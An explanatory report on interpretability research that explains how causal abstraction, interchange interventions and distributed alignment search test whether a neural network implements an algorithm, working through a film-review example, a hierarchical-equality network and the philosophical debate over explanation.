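# Linking a neural network's behaviour, internal representations and hardware: when the links explain more than correlation

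## Three descriptions of one network and the standard for explanation

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Engineers choose the form of those operations. Training then automatically adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit example data, and this determines most of what the finished program does. Nobody writes down the rules the program ends up following, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work them out. Its findings usually link two descriptions of the same network. For example, a finding might be that certain internal numbers represent a concept, or that a group of components carries out a task. Some of these links explain why the network behaves as it does, while others are only correlations, and much of the debate in the field is about which are which.

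Early methods mostly measured which pixels or words of an input most affected the output, without looking inside the network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, liken that work to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained people by stimulus and response. In their view, mechanistic interpretability, the search for representations and algorithms inside the network, repeats psychology's shift away from behaviourism in the 1960s.

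The comparison is a little odd, because network researchers can examine a system's internals at will, which psychologists could never do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present this as a paradox. A researcher with the files can read every number in the network, compute the output for any input and alter any internal value precisely. She still does not understand the system, because she lacks a translation from those numbers to a statement of what the network is doing.

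### One film review, described three times

A language model is a network that has learned to continue text. Given "The first hour drags, but the ending is superb. Overall the review is", the model continues with "positive".

A *behavioural description* of the model covers which outputs it gives for which inputs, but not its internals. The output is a probability for every possible next word, so the full behavioural description is a function $p(y \mid x)$ from texts $x$ to probabilities of continuations $y$. For example, it might show that the probability of "positive" is 0.9 here, falls to 0.2 when "superb" becomes "feeble", and doesn't change when someone adds the director's name. An accuracy score would leave out these details.

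A network's behaviour, together with some knowledge of its training, can explain a fair amount about it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The training goal alone predicts such gaps, because a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, and people presumably write "30" more often than "29". But behaviour does not show how a network reaches its answer, since two networks can agree on every input anyone has tried and still work differently inside. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) mention vision models in which researchers found such a difference.

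A *representational description* covers what happens inside the network. The network computes in stages, called *layers*. If $a^{(0)}$ is the text turned into numbers, layer $l$ takes the previous list of numbers and computes the next, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last list gives the output. The numbers in these lists are the *activations*, and they change with every input. The *weights* are the numbers inside the functions $f^{(l)}$. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The representational description adds what the activations stand for and which algorithm operates on them. For example, it might propose that early layers score each word as praise or blame, that "but" makes the second clause count for more, that the activations of layer 12 hold a running verdict, and that later layers turn the verdict into a word. Every part of this account is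 a guess, because the equations specify only how the numbers are computed, not what they stand for.

A *hardware description* covers the physical computation. Each layer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. A graphics processor stores each weight as a pattern of bits, for example 16 of them. A compiler splits the multiplication into blocks and spreads them over thousands of arithmetic units. The order in which these units add partial results depends on the chip and the software, and it slightly affects the total because of rounding. The compiler may also merge steps that are separate in the equations, so the chip does not have to store a value for each step.

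An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system while the rest runs as usual. Researchers can intervene at the level of each of the three descriptions. Replacing "superb" with "feeble" changes the input. Overwriting layer 12's activations with the values they take on a hostile review changes the activations, and flipping a bit in memory changes the hardware's state.

### The rule that links the descriptions

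An *interpreting scheme* is a stated rule that translates states, and where possible interventions, from one description into another. Engineers wrote the scheme that links the chip to the activations. The number format fixes which number each bit pattern stands for, and the compiled program fixes where each number is stored in memory. Nobody wrote a scheme that links the activations to an algorithm about verdicts, so researchers have to propose one and defend it.

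One simple candidate goes like this. Choose a list of numbers $w$ as long as the activations of layer 12, and a constant $b$. Multiply each activation by its partner in $w$, add everything up, and read the verdict as favourable when $w\cdot a^{(12)} + b$ is above zero. That translates states. To translate the intervention "make the verdict unfavourable", pick a target value $t$ below zero and replace the activations by

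$$a' = a^{(12)} - \frac{w\cdot a^{(12)} + b - t}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w .$$

This moves the activations along $w$ just far enough for the sum to come out at $t$, and changes nothing at right angles to $w$. Now the scheme sticks its neck out, since it implies that the model will call the review negative. A scheme that translates only states implies nothing about changes, however well it fits the reviews. (Causal abstraction is the exact form of the stronger demand, that algorithm and network agree on the effects of matching interventions.)

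One can describe a network without a scheme. As Davies and Khakzar observe, one can always call the activations "the representation" and the run from input to output "the algorithm". But these labels apply to every trained network, so they give no information about a particular one.

### Marr's levels, and where the weights go

Researchers usually separate such descriptions using a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The *computational* level concerns what problem a system solves and why, the *algorithmic* or *representational* level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level concerns how those are physically realised. Marr and colleagues illustrate the levels with a cash register, which adds prices. It might do so in decimal digits with carrying, in binary or in Roman numerals, and it might run on gears or on silicon.

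Marr's levels match the review's three descriptions closely but not exactly. His top level, the computational level, includes the goal, whereas a behavioural description includes the mistakes. For example, a faulty cash register that drops a penny on every tenth sale is still an adding machine at the computational level, but its behavioural description includes the missing pennies.

The two lower levels, algorithm and implementation, are harder to tell apart. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. The goal is reward, and the algorithm is Q-learning, a way of estimating how much reward each action will bring. The architecture of the neural network (how many layers, of what type, wired how) counts as implementation. But when they analyse DQN's image-processing network on its own, the architecture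 becomes the algorithm and the choice of processor becomes the implementation. The shift is deliberate. Hamrick and Mohamed hold that an analyst can zoom in and out of a system, and they welcome disagreement about placement because it exposes hidden assumptions. Davies and Khakzar object that the DQN analysis describes the procedure that trains the network. Knowing that Q-learning did the training does not reveal what the trained network does with a picture of a paddle and a ball.

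He and colleagues start from trained networks and put units, weights, layers and attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) at the implementation level. They put two popular tools for studying activations, the geometry of activation patterns and sparse autoencoders, at the algorithmic level. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express activations as a longer list with only a few entries active at a time. Ku and colleagues agree about units and weights but put both tools at the implementation level. Their algorithmic level consists mostly of experiments on behaviour, such as asking a model how similar two colours are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count both the matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them as implementation.

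If a sparse autoencoder finds a sentiment feature in layer 12, the finding is therefore an algorithmic result under the 2024 proposal but an implementation result under the 2025 one. Similarly, a claim to have explained a model "at the implementation level" may be about its weights or the chip it runs on. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the boundary between the two levels. Using the terms "representational" and "hardware" avoids some of this ambiguity because the weights can appear in both descriptions, as numbers in the equations and as bit patterns on the chip. The number format defines how the bit patterns encode the numbers.

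Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that one can describe an implementation coarsely, by modules, or finely, by neurons. Zooming in on a single neuron does not by itself move the explanation to another of Marr's levels.

### Realising a state and causing one

Suppose a gear in a mechanical cash register sits at its seventh tooth. In that machine, holding a 7 consists of having the gear in that position, so the position does not cause the register to hold a 7. Philosophers say that the position *realises* the state.

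Activations relate to an algorithm in the same way. If the scheme above is right, activations with $w\cdot a^{(12)} + b > 0$ realise a favourable verdict, and many different lists of activations do so, just as many different registers can hold a 7. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a term from philosophy for the general relation. They say that a network's properties *supervene* on its low-level mathematical facts, which means that the properties cannot differ unless those facts differ.

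Within each description, earlier states cause later ones. The activations of layer 12 cause those of layer 13, and an earlier state of the chip causes a later one. But states in one description do not cause states in another. If a researcher defines the verdict by the sign of $w\cdot a^{(12)} + b$, the verdict will match the activations on every review. The definition guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the network uses the verdict. "The verdict produced the label" and "the activations produced the label" can also both be true of the same event, so they do not compete as explanations. At most, a link between descriptions lets us translate causal claims, so that a claim about changing the verdict becomes a true claim about changing the activations.

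The best-known test of whether a part matters to what the whole does is *mutual manipulability*, which the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver set out in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A component belongs to the mechanism of an activity if it is part of the thing that performs the activity, if some intervention on the component changes the activity, and if some intervention on the activity changes what the component does. For the review, an experimenter alters layer 12 and observes the label, then switches the model from translating reviews to labelling them and observes layer 12. Either result alone leaves the question open. Craver and colleagues give the example of regions of the prefrontal cortex that become active when people deceive, where it is still debated whether those regions play any causal role in the deception. Intervening on the activity also has a known weakness. Nobody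 can change what the whole network does without changing some of its parts, usually beginning with the input, so the experiment is never an intervention on the whole alone.

### What an explanation has to answer

Craver's test relies on a more general account of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). On this *interventionist* standard, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the things that explain it had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down would not cause one. Air pressure helps explain the storm because changing the pressure would change the weather.

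For Woodward, an intervention on $X$ that tests its effect on $Y$ must set $X$ and override whatever normally determines it. It must affect $Y$ only through $X$, and it must not come bundled with another cause of $Y$. If $X$ is meant to be the verdict, overwriting all of layer 12 with values from a hostile review fails this test, because the layer presumably also holds information about genre, tone and length, which changes too. The same experiment is a good intervention if the claim is about layer 12 as a whole.

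The standard can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose one researcher thinks the model adds up the scores of all the words and gives extra weight to what follows "but", and another thinks it ignores everything except the last clause. Both predict "positive" for the review above, and both might be right about most reviews in a test set. They disagree about the intermediate steps, and so about what happens when someone changes the stored score of "drags". Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction. They call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. However, matching a step such as "score of *drags*" to a list of activations requires an interpreting scheme, so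 how well their definition works depends on the scheme used.

Vilas and colleagues think much published work falls short of this standard even when it includes interventions. Researchers find a component whose removal changes the behaviour, but don't explain what operation it performs. Their example is work on factual recall in a GPT model, where researchers had located middle layers that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts as expected. Knowing that a component matters tells us what would happen without it, but little about what would happen under other changes. Ku and colleagues are more optimistic, and take results from such methods to show that internal representations are causally responsible for what models do. Much of their disagreement is about how strong a claim an experiment can support.

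### Three rungs of evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairly precise way to measure that strength. It sorts claims about networks by the "ladder" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern mathematics of causation. The rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper illustrates all three rungs with refusal (a chat model declining a harmful request), but uses sentiment only for the lowest. The film review example extends fairly easily to the other two.

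*Association* means that one thing helps to predict another. Formally, $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$, where $h$ is some internal state and $y$ the label. One way to test for it is to collect layer-12 activations for many labelled reviews and fit a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the activations. If the probe gets 92% right on reviews it has not seen, as Joshi and colleagues suppose, we can conclude that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment, or even that the model represents sentiment there. An earlier layer might hold something else that affects both the layer-12 activations and the label, and the model might never use what the probe picks up.

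In an *intervention*, the experimenter sets the network's state herself and measures the effect on its behaviour. In Pearl's notation, the quantity is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where *do* marks a value set from outside rather than produced by the network's normal running. Suppose that shifting the activations along $w$ in several hundred reviews lowers the average probability of "positive" from 0.8 to 0.3. This would show that changing these activations changes the label on reviews like the ones tested. It would not show that this is *the* sentiment mechanism, because other routes through the network may be just as able to change the label, and changing a component can be enough to alter the behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't normally depend on it.

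*Counterfactual* questions concern one particular run. For example, would the network have labelled this positive review negative if the layer-12 activations had been those of the hostile review? An average is not enough to answer this, because it can fall from 0.8 to 0.3 even if the output for some reviews does not change at all. Pearl's three-step method is to infer from the observed run any unrecorded factors that shaped it, make the change, then compute forward with those factors held fixed. A successful answer supports the claim that the change would have made this review's label negative, but not the same claim about the next review or the claim that layer 12 encodes sentiment.

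Joshi and colleagues hold that overwriting activations performs only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are really interventional claims worded as counterfactuals. For raw activations, the two kinds of claim seem to be the same, or nearly so. Unlike a patient, who cannot both take a drug and not take it, a model can process the same review twice, and with the weights fixed and no random sampling there seem to be no unrecorded factors left to infer. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when overwriting activations coincides with a true counterfactual. The difference matters more for the counterfactual that people usually care about, which is whether the label would have been negative if the *verdict* had been unfavourable. Many different lists of activations realise an unfavourable verdict, and they need not all lead to the same output. Rerunning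 the model does not determine which list to use or what else in the layer should stay the same, so somebody has to specify both.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. This figure is tentative because a language model did the first round of annotation, under human oversight, and the papers were not a stratified sample. It also depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which some authors may not intend. The figure measures loose wording more than wrong results, as Joshi and colleagues also present it.

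### Identifiability

Even evidence from the right rung can fit several explanations. *Identifiability* concerns whether the available evidence rules out all but one explanation, or all but one class of equivalent explanations. Joshi and colleagues define it using the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. Hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart form an equivalence class. An estimand is identifiable up to these classes if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and a different value for each class. Knowing the value then identifies the class, but not which hypothesis within it is correct.

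A toy case shows what goes wrong without it. Let a layer hold just two numbers, made from the verdict $v$ (+1 or −1) and the genre $g$ (+1 for comedy, −1 for drama):

$$a_1 = v + g, \qquad a_2 = v - g .$$

Suppose every comedy in the data was praised and every drama was panned, so $v = g$ and $a_2 = 0$ throughout. Then $(a_1+a_2)/2$, $(a_1-a_2)/2$ and $a_1/2$ all predict the label perfectly, though the first is the verdict, the second is the genre, and the third is a blend of the two. Intervening may not help to tell them apart. If a researcher who has chosen $a_1/2$ lowers $a_1$ from 2 to −2, this turns a praised comedy into a panned drama. The label flips, but the researcher can't tell whether the change in verdict or the change in genre caused it. A single praised drama would show what each formula measures, because there $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 2$, and the three formulas give 1, −1 and 0.

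Joshi and colleagues use the same pair of concepts to make the general point that if sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, no method that relies on that variation will recover them separately. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The problem is especially bad for methods that learn to compress and reconstruct activations, because adding any invertible scrambling after the compressor and its inverse before the reconstructor changes what every coordinate means without affecting the reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders add a penalty that favours lists with few active entries, which removes some of these alternatives but is not guaranteed to remove the rest.

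Some researchers doubt that any of this needs settling. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a pragmatic approach that judges methods by their performance on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the goal, which requires the task to rule out internal explanations that would work for the task but not for the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the kind of input changed. The reply seems fair, but much of the pragmatic approach still stands, because how much one has to identify depends on what one wants to do. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting reviews into two piles requires identifying the coordinates only up to an invertible linear remixing. Steering a model towards praise requires identifying the right group of coordinates, but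 not how they mix within the group. Editing one stored fact without changing related facts requires identifying each coordinate separately.

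## Theory: what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

The scheme for the film review translated a single quantity, the verdict. An algorithm usually has several quantities and specifies how each depends on the others. Saying that a network *implements* the algorithm means that those dependencies also hold inside the network, a claim that *causal abstraction* makes precise.

Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces the theory to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, who began with a puzzle about cholesterol rather than with neural networks. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increased and decreased the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore covers several interventions with different results, and a model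 that contains only the total can't predict all of their effects correctly.

### The condition

A *causal model* consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. A network already has this form, with one variable per unit. An algorithm has it too, once someone writes down its inputs, intermediate results and output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relate the two by the condition

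$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

which has to hold for every intervention $i$ in an agreed set. The symbols mean the following.

- $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model (here the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model (here the algorithm).
- $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that intervention in place. Feeding in an input counts as an intervention.
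- $\mathrm{Run}$ computes the model forward and returns the value of every variable, including the intermediate ones.
- $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values.
- $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same values as if we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. In the film review example, $\tau$ was the rule about the sign of $w\cdot a^{(12)} + b$, and $\omega$ translated "move the activations along $w$ until the sum is negative" into "make the verdict unfavourable".

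When the condition holds, the algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network. The two translations may leave some network states untranslated, but they must cover everything on the algorithm's side, so every value of the algorithm's variables needs at least one counterpart in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also requires the interventions to be modular. The order of interventions on different variables must not matter, and a later intervention on the same variable must erase the earlier one. Without modularity, the "variables" would not be parts that one can change separately.

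*Constructive abstraction* is a special case in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network units, the groups don't overlap, and a separate function maps each group's values to a value of its variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such alignment combines three operations: leaving some units out, merging each remaining group into one variable, and merging values that make no difference to the algorithm.

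### A network that compares pairs

The *hierarchical equality* task is a small example that lets us check all of this by hand. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs contain matching objects or if neither does. So the answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair matches. Psychologists use versions of the task to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons, for example, have not succeeded.

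The obvious algorithm is a circuit with three comparisons. Let the inputs $A_1, \dots, A_4$ be 0 or 1. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3 = A_4$, and the answer $C$ is 1 (yes) if $B_1 = B_2$. Each of $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ is 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard set beside it a network with four inputs $x_1, \dots, x_4$, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Written out, the first layer is

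$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The second layer and the output are

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),\quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2),$$

$$g_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2),\quad g_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4),$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4).$$

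The interpreting scheme assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$. Each variable is 1 if its two units are equal. The scheme assigns the output $y$ to $C$, where $y \le 0$ means yes and $y > 0$ means no. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

The minus signs in the last formula are essential, so a copy of the example that prints both weights as +0.99 is wrong. With +0.99, the input (1, 0, 0, 1) would give 1.98, which means no under the scheme. The right answer is yes, because both pairs differ. A larger hand-built network by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the weight $-(1-\varepsilon)$ in the same place, with $\varepsilon$ small and positive.

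For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer should be no, and the network outputs 0.01. We then run the network on the same input, but overwrite $h_3$ and $h_4$ with the values they have when the input is (0, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair does match.

| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4$ | $y$ | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
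| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) with $h_3, h_4$ from (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) with $h_3, h_4$ from (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |

The circuit predicts the change in the third row. Setting $B_2$ to 1 while $B_1$ stays at 1 makes $C$ equal to 1, which means yes.

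This is a fairly weak test, though, because the two inputs happen to agree on $h_1$ and $h_2$. After the swap, the whole first layer is the same as on (0, 0, 1, 1), so the output has to be the same too. The last row is a stronger test. Both inputs give yes on their own, but the circuit predicts no when the first pair's result from one is combined with the second pair's result from the other, and the network does output no.

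Suppose we set both $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 5 while the first pair matches. The two units are equal, so the scheme would translate them to $B_2 = 1$ and the circuit would output yes. But the network outputs $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, which means no. The abstraction holds only because its translation is partial. It covers the pairs of values that $h_3$ and $h_4$ take on some real input, and (5, 5) never occurs.

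### Interchange interventions and their score

The swap above is an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. The *base* is the input that the network is processing, and the *source* is the input that supplies the replacement values. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm, replacing the matching variable with its value on the source, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Taking values from real inputs avoids cases like (5, 5), at least when the swap replaces only one group. Combinations of groups may still be new to the network.

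*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 ways to swap $B_2$ in the example, and the network's output matches the circuit's in all of them. If a researcher overlooks $h_3$ and matches $B_2$ to $h_4$ alone, the network still answers all 16 ordinary inputs correctly, so its behaviour does not reveal the mistake. But the IIA falls to 176 out of 256, or 69%, because $h_4$ responds to a mismatch in only one direction.

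Even the 69% score overstates how good the bad alignment is. In half of the 256 cases, the base and the source agree on $B_2$, so the circuit predicts no change, and an intervention that did nothing would pass. The baseline score for yes-or-no tasks like this one is therefore roughly 50%.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for all variables means that all possible interventions produce the same effect in the algorithm and the network. Researchers can check this directly in a toy network, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did with code for their hand-built network, which handles three shapes and so has $3^4 = 81$ inputs. Even there, swapping both intermediate variables at once, each from its own source input, gives $81^3 = 531{,}441$ combinations. A language model has too many combinations to check them all, so researchers have to test a sample.

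IIA is limited as a test of the condition above because it compares only final outputs, whereas $\mathrm{Run}$ covers every variable. It is also an average, so an alignment can score 99% and still fail every time on one rare kind of input. Beckers and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the largest discrepancy instead, which would expose that failure. The largest discrepancy is much harder to measure in large systems because it requires finding the worst case.

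### When the units are the wrong parts

In the example so far, each variable had its own units. Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "P and Q" from two inputs that are 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

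with the answer "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8 > 0$. (The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is just the input rotated by that angle.) The network is right on all four inputs. The candidate algorithm stores P, stores Q, and combines them.

One possible alignment matches P to $h_1$ and Q to $h_2$. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm replaces P with "true" and outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ takes its source value of 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". Because the outputs differ, the network doesn't implement the algorithm under this alignment.

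Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° first changes the result, because the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and rotating forward again gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$, and the answer is "true", as predicted. The network already implemented the algorithm, with each variable spread over both units.

A *translation*, in the technical sense, is an invertible re-expression of this kind, so it loses no information. In this report, the *alignment map* is the function that translates the activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm an *abstraction-under-translation* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. The earlier edit to the film review's layer 12 was an example. If the target $t$ comes from another review, moving the activations along $w$ is an interchange intervention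 on one rotated coordinate.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation of a trained network in advance. Earlier studies tested alignments between variables and groups of neurons one by one. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), developed by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns a rotation instead.

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze it. Write down the candidate algorithm, which also stays fixed.
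2. Make a set of examples, each with a base, one or more sources, and a choice of which variable to swap. Run the algorithm with that swap to get the label that the network *should* give.
3. Choose a layer, and choose how many rotated coordinates each variable may occupy. Start with some rotation matrix $R$.
4. Rotate the base's and source's activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish. For a single source, the new activations are

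$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1 R\,h_{\text{source}}\right),$$

where $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps all the others.

5. Measure how far the network's output is from the label, and adjust $R$ slightly to reduce the error. Repeat with many examples, then report the IIA.

DAS adjusts $R$ by gradient descent, the same technique used to train networks. Only $R$ changes, so the network can't learn the task from DAS. But DAS does search a very large space of ways to divide up the activations for the division that makes the candidate algorithm appear correct.

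Later papers keep the basic method. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a separate set of coordinates for activity that doesn't matter to the behaviour. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the manual choice in step 3. Its variant, Boundless DAS, uses a mask with values between 0 and 1 to learn how many coordinates each variable needs.

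### What the search found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, using random lists of numbers to represent the objects. The networks solved the task perfectly, even with objects that weren't in the training data. The researchers asked whether the networks had learned the circuit with its two intermediate comparisons.

In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The closest alignment without a rotation reached 0.73, and a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached 0.60. The brute-force search presumably did worse than the other unrotated alignment because it tried only windows of neighbouring neurons. So the network matched the algorithm, but only after a rotation of its activations. In the third layer, no alignment did much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing, perhaps because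 the network had already combined the two comparisons by then.

The test also distinguished between algorithms that behave identically. One alternative stores which object came first and does all the comparing in the final step. It solves the task as well as the circuit does, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55.

They then tested whether the network had stored the result of the left comparison or a record of the two objects, from which the result can be worked out. They fitted a second rotation inside the coordinates for the left comparison, looking for the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 0.50, so this search found no sign that the network stored the object there.

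In another task, BERT, a language model from 2018, had to judge whether one sentence implies a second that differs in one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The candidate algorithm stores whether the first word implies the second (the "word relation") and whether the sentences contain a negation, and reverses the word relation if they do. DAS again found an IIA of 1.00, in layer 9. But this time the second rotation split the word relation into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98.

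Swapping both words also swaps any relation between them, so the basic experiment can't distinguish a stored relation from the information needed to work it out. A network can therefore get a perfect score for a variable it hasn't computed yet. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe what BERT stores as a "data structure". A further check, beyond interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), revealed it.

All of these scores come from the examples used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts, so it is important to know what DAS can find in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which answer at chance. The IIA didn't rise above chance in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a sign that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random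 structure. That seems right for small networks, and it supports the equality result. The result for large layers is less reassuring, because DAS found usable structure there that didn't come from training.

### "No computation without abstraction"

Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a general principle, "no computation without abstraction", from the theory. Under this principle, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. The principle leaves open whether this condition is also sufficient.

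Even as a necessary condition, the principle is hard to use against a claim. A low IIA rules out only the alignment tested, as in the "P and Q" network before its rotation, and a search that finds no good alignment may have missed one. The principle also sets no limit on how complicated a translation may be, and a 2025 theorem implies that without such a limit it excludes almost nothing.

One of their examples shows the reason for the caution about sufficiency. In a second circuit for the equality task, the variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches. Another variable, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies $D_2$. No variable compares the second pair on its own, but one can define $B_2$ as "$D_1$ and $D_2$ agree", which always gives the correct result for that comparison. The redefinition is invertible, so the original circuit,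 with its two comparisons, is a translation of this one.

The matching interventions look odd, however. Setting $B_1$ to 1 requires holding $D_1$ at 1 and also replacing the function for $D_2$ with one that compares only the second pair. Holding $D_1$ at 1 without changing anything else doesn't affect the output. Many people would deny that a system like this solves the task by comparing two verdicts, and Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this intuition.

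They are nevertheless inclined to treat abstraction-under-translation as sufficient too, because it meets the interventionist standard. With the translation, an experimenter can correctly answer every question about what would happen if $B_1$ or $B_2$ were different, and knows how to change them. For one precisely defined task, it's hard to say what else an explanation should provide. They add that people usually also want an explanation to help predict what a system will do with untried inputs, and that not every mapping does this. So the official principle states a necessary condition, and their argument for sufficiency is strongest when the explanation doesn't need to generalise to new inputs.

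It is also unclear which notion of abstraction the principle should refer to. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several related notions suits which situation. Constructive abstraction compares how the algorithm and the low-level model respond to interventions. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter, *mechanism-level* version, which also requires each function of the algorithm to correspond to an identifiable piece of the low-level model and to agree with it under the translation between the two models. They leave to future work how often typical abstractions meet this requirement.

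### Two kinds of dissent

Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that a computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they name the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini among those who explicitly deny this. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Piccinini defends a *mechanistic account*, on which a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states by a rule that depends on differences between the states and not on what they are made of. "Function" here means what a thing is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. A rock whose heating and cooling happened to match an algorithm exactly would therefore not compute, because the rock is not for computing.

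Piccinini could presumably agree that an implemented algorithm must fit the system's causal structure and still deny that the fit makes the system a computer. Training plausibly gives a network as a whole a function, because it keeps the changes that improve the answers. But that doesn't settle whether two of the network's units, or eight rotated coordinates, have the function of comparing a pair, and an IIA of 1.00 doesn't obviously settle it either.

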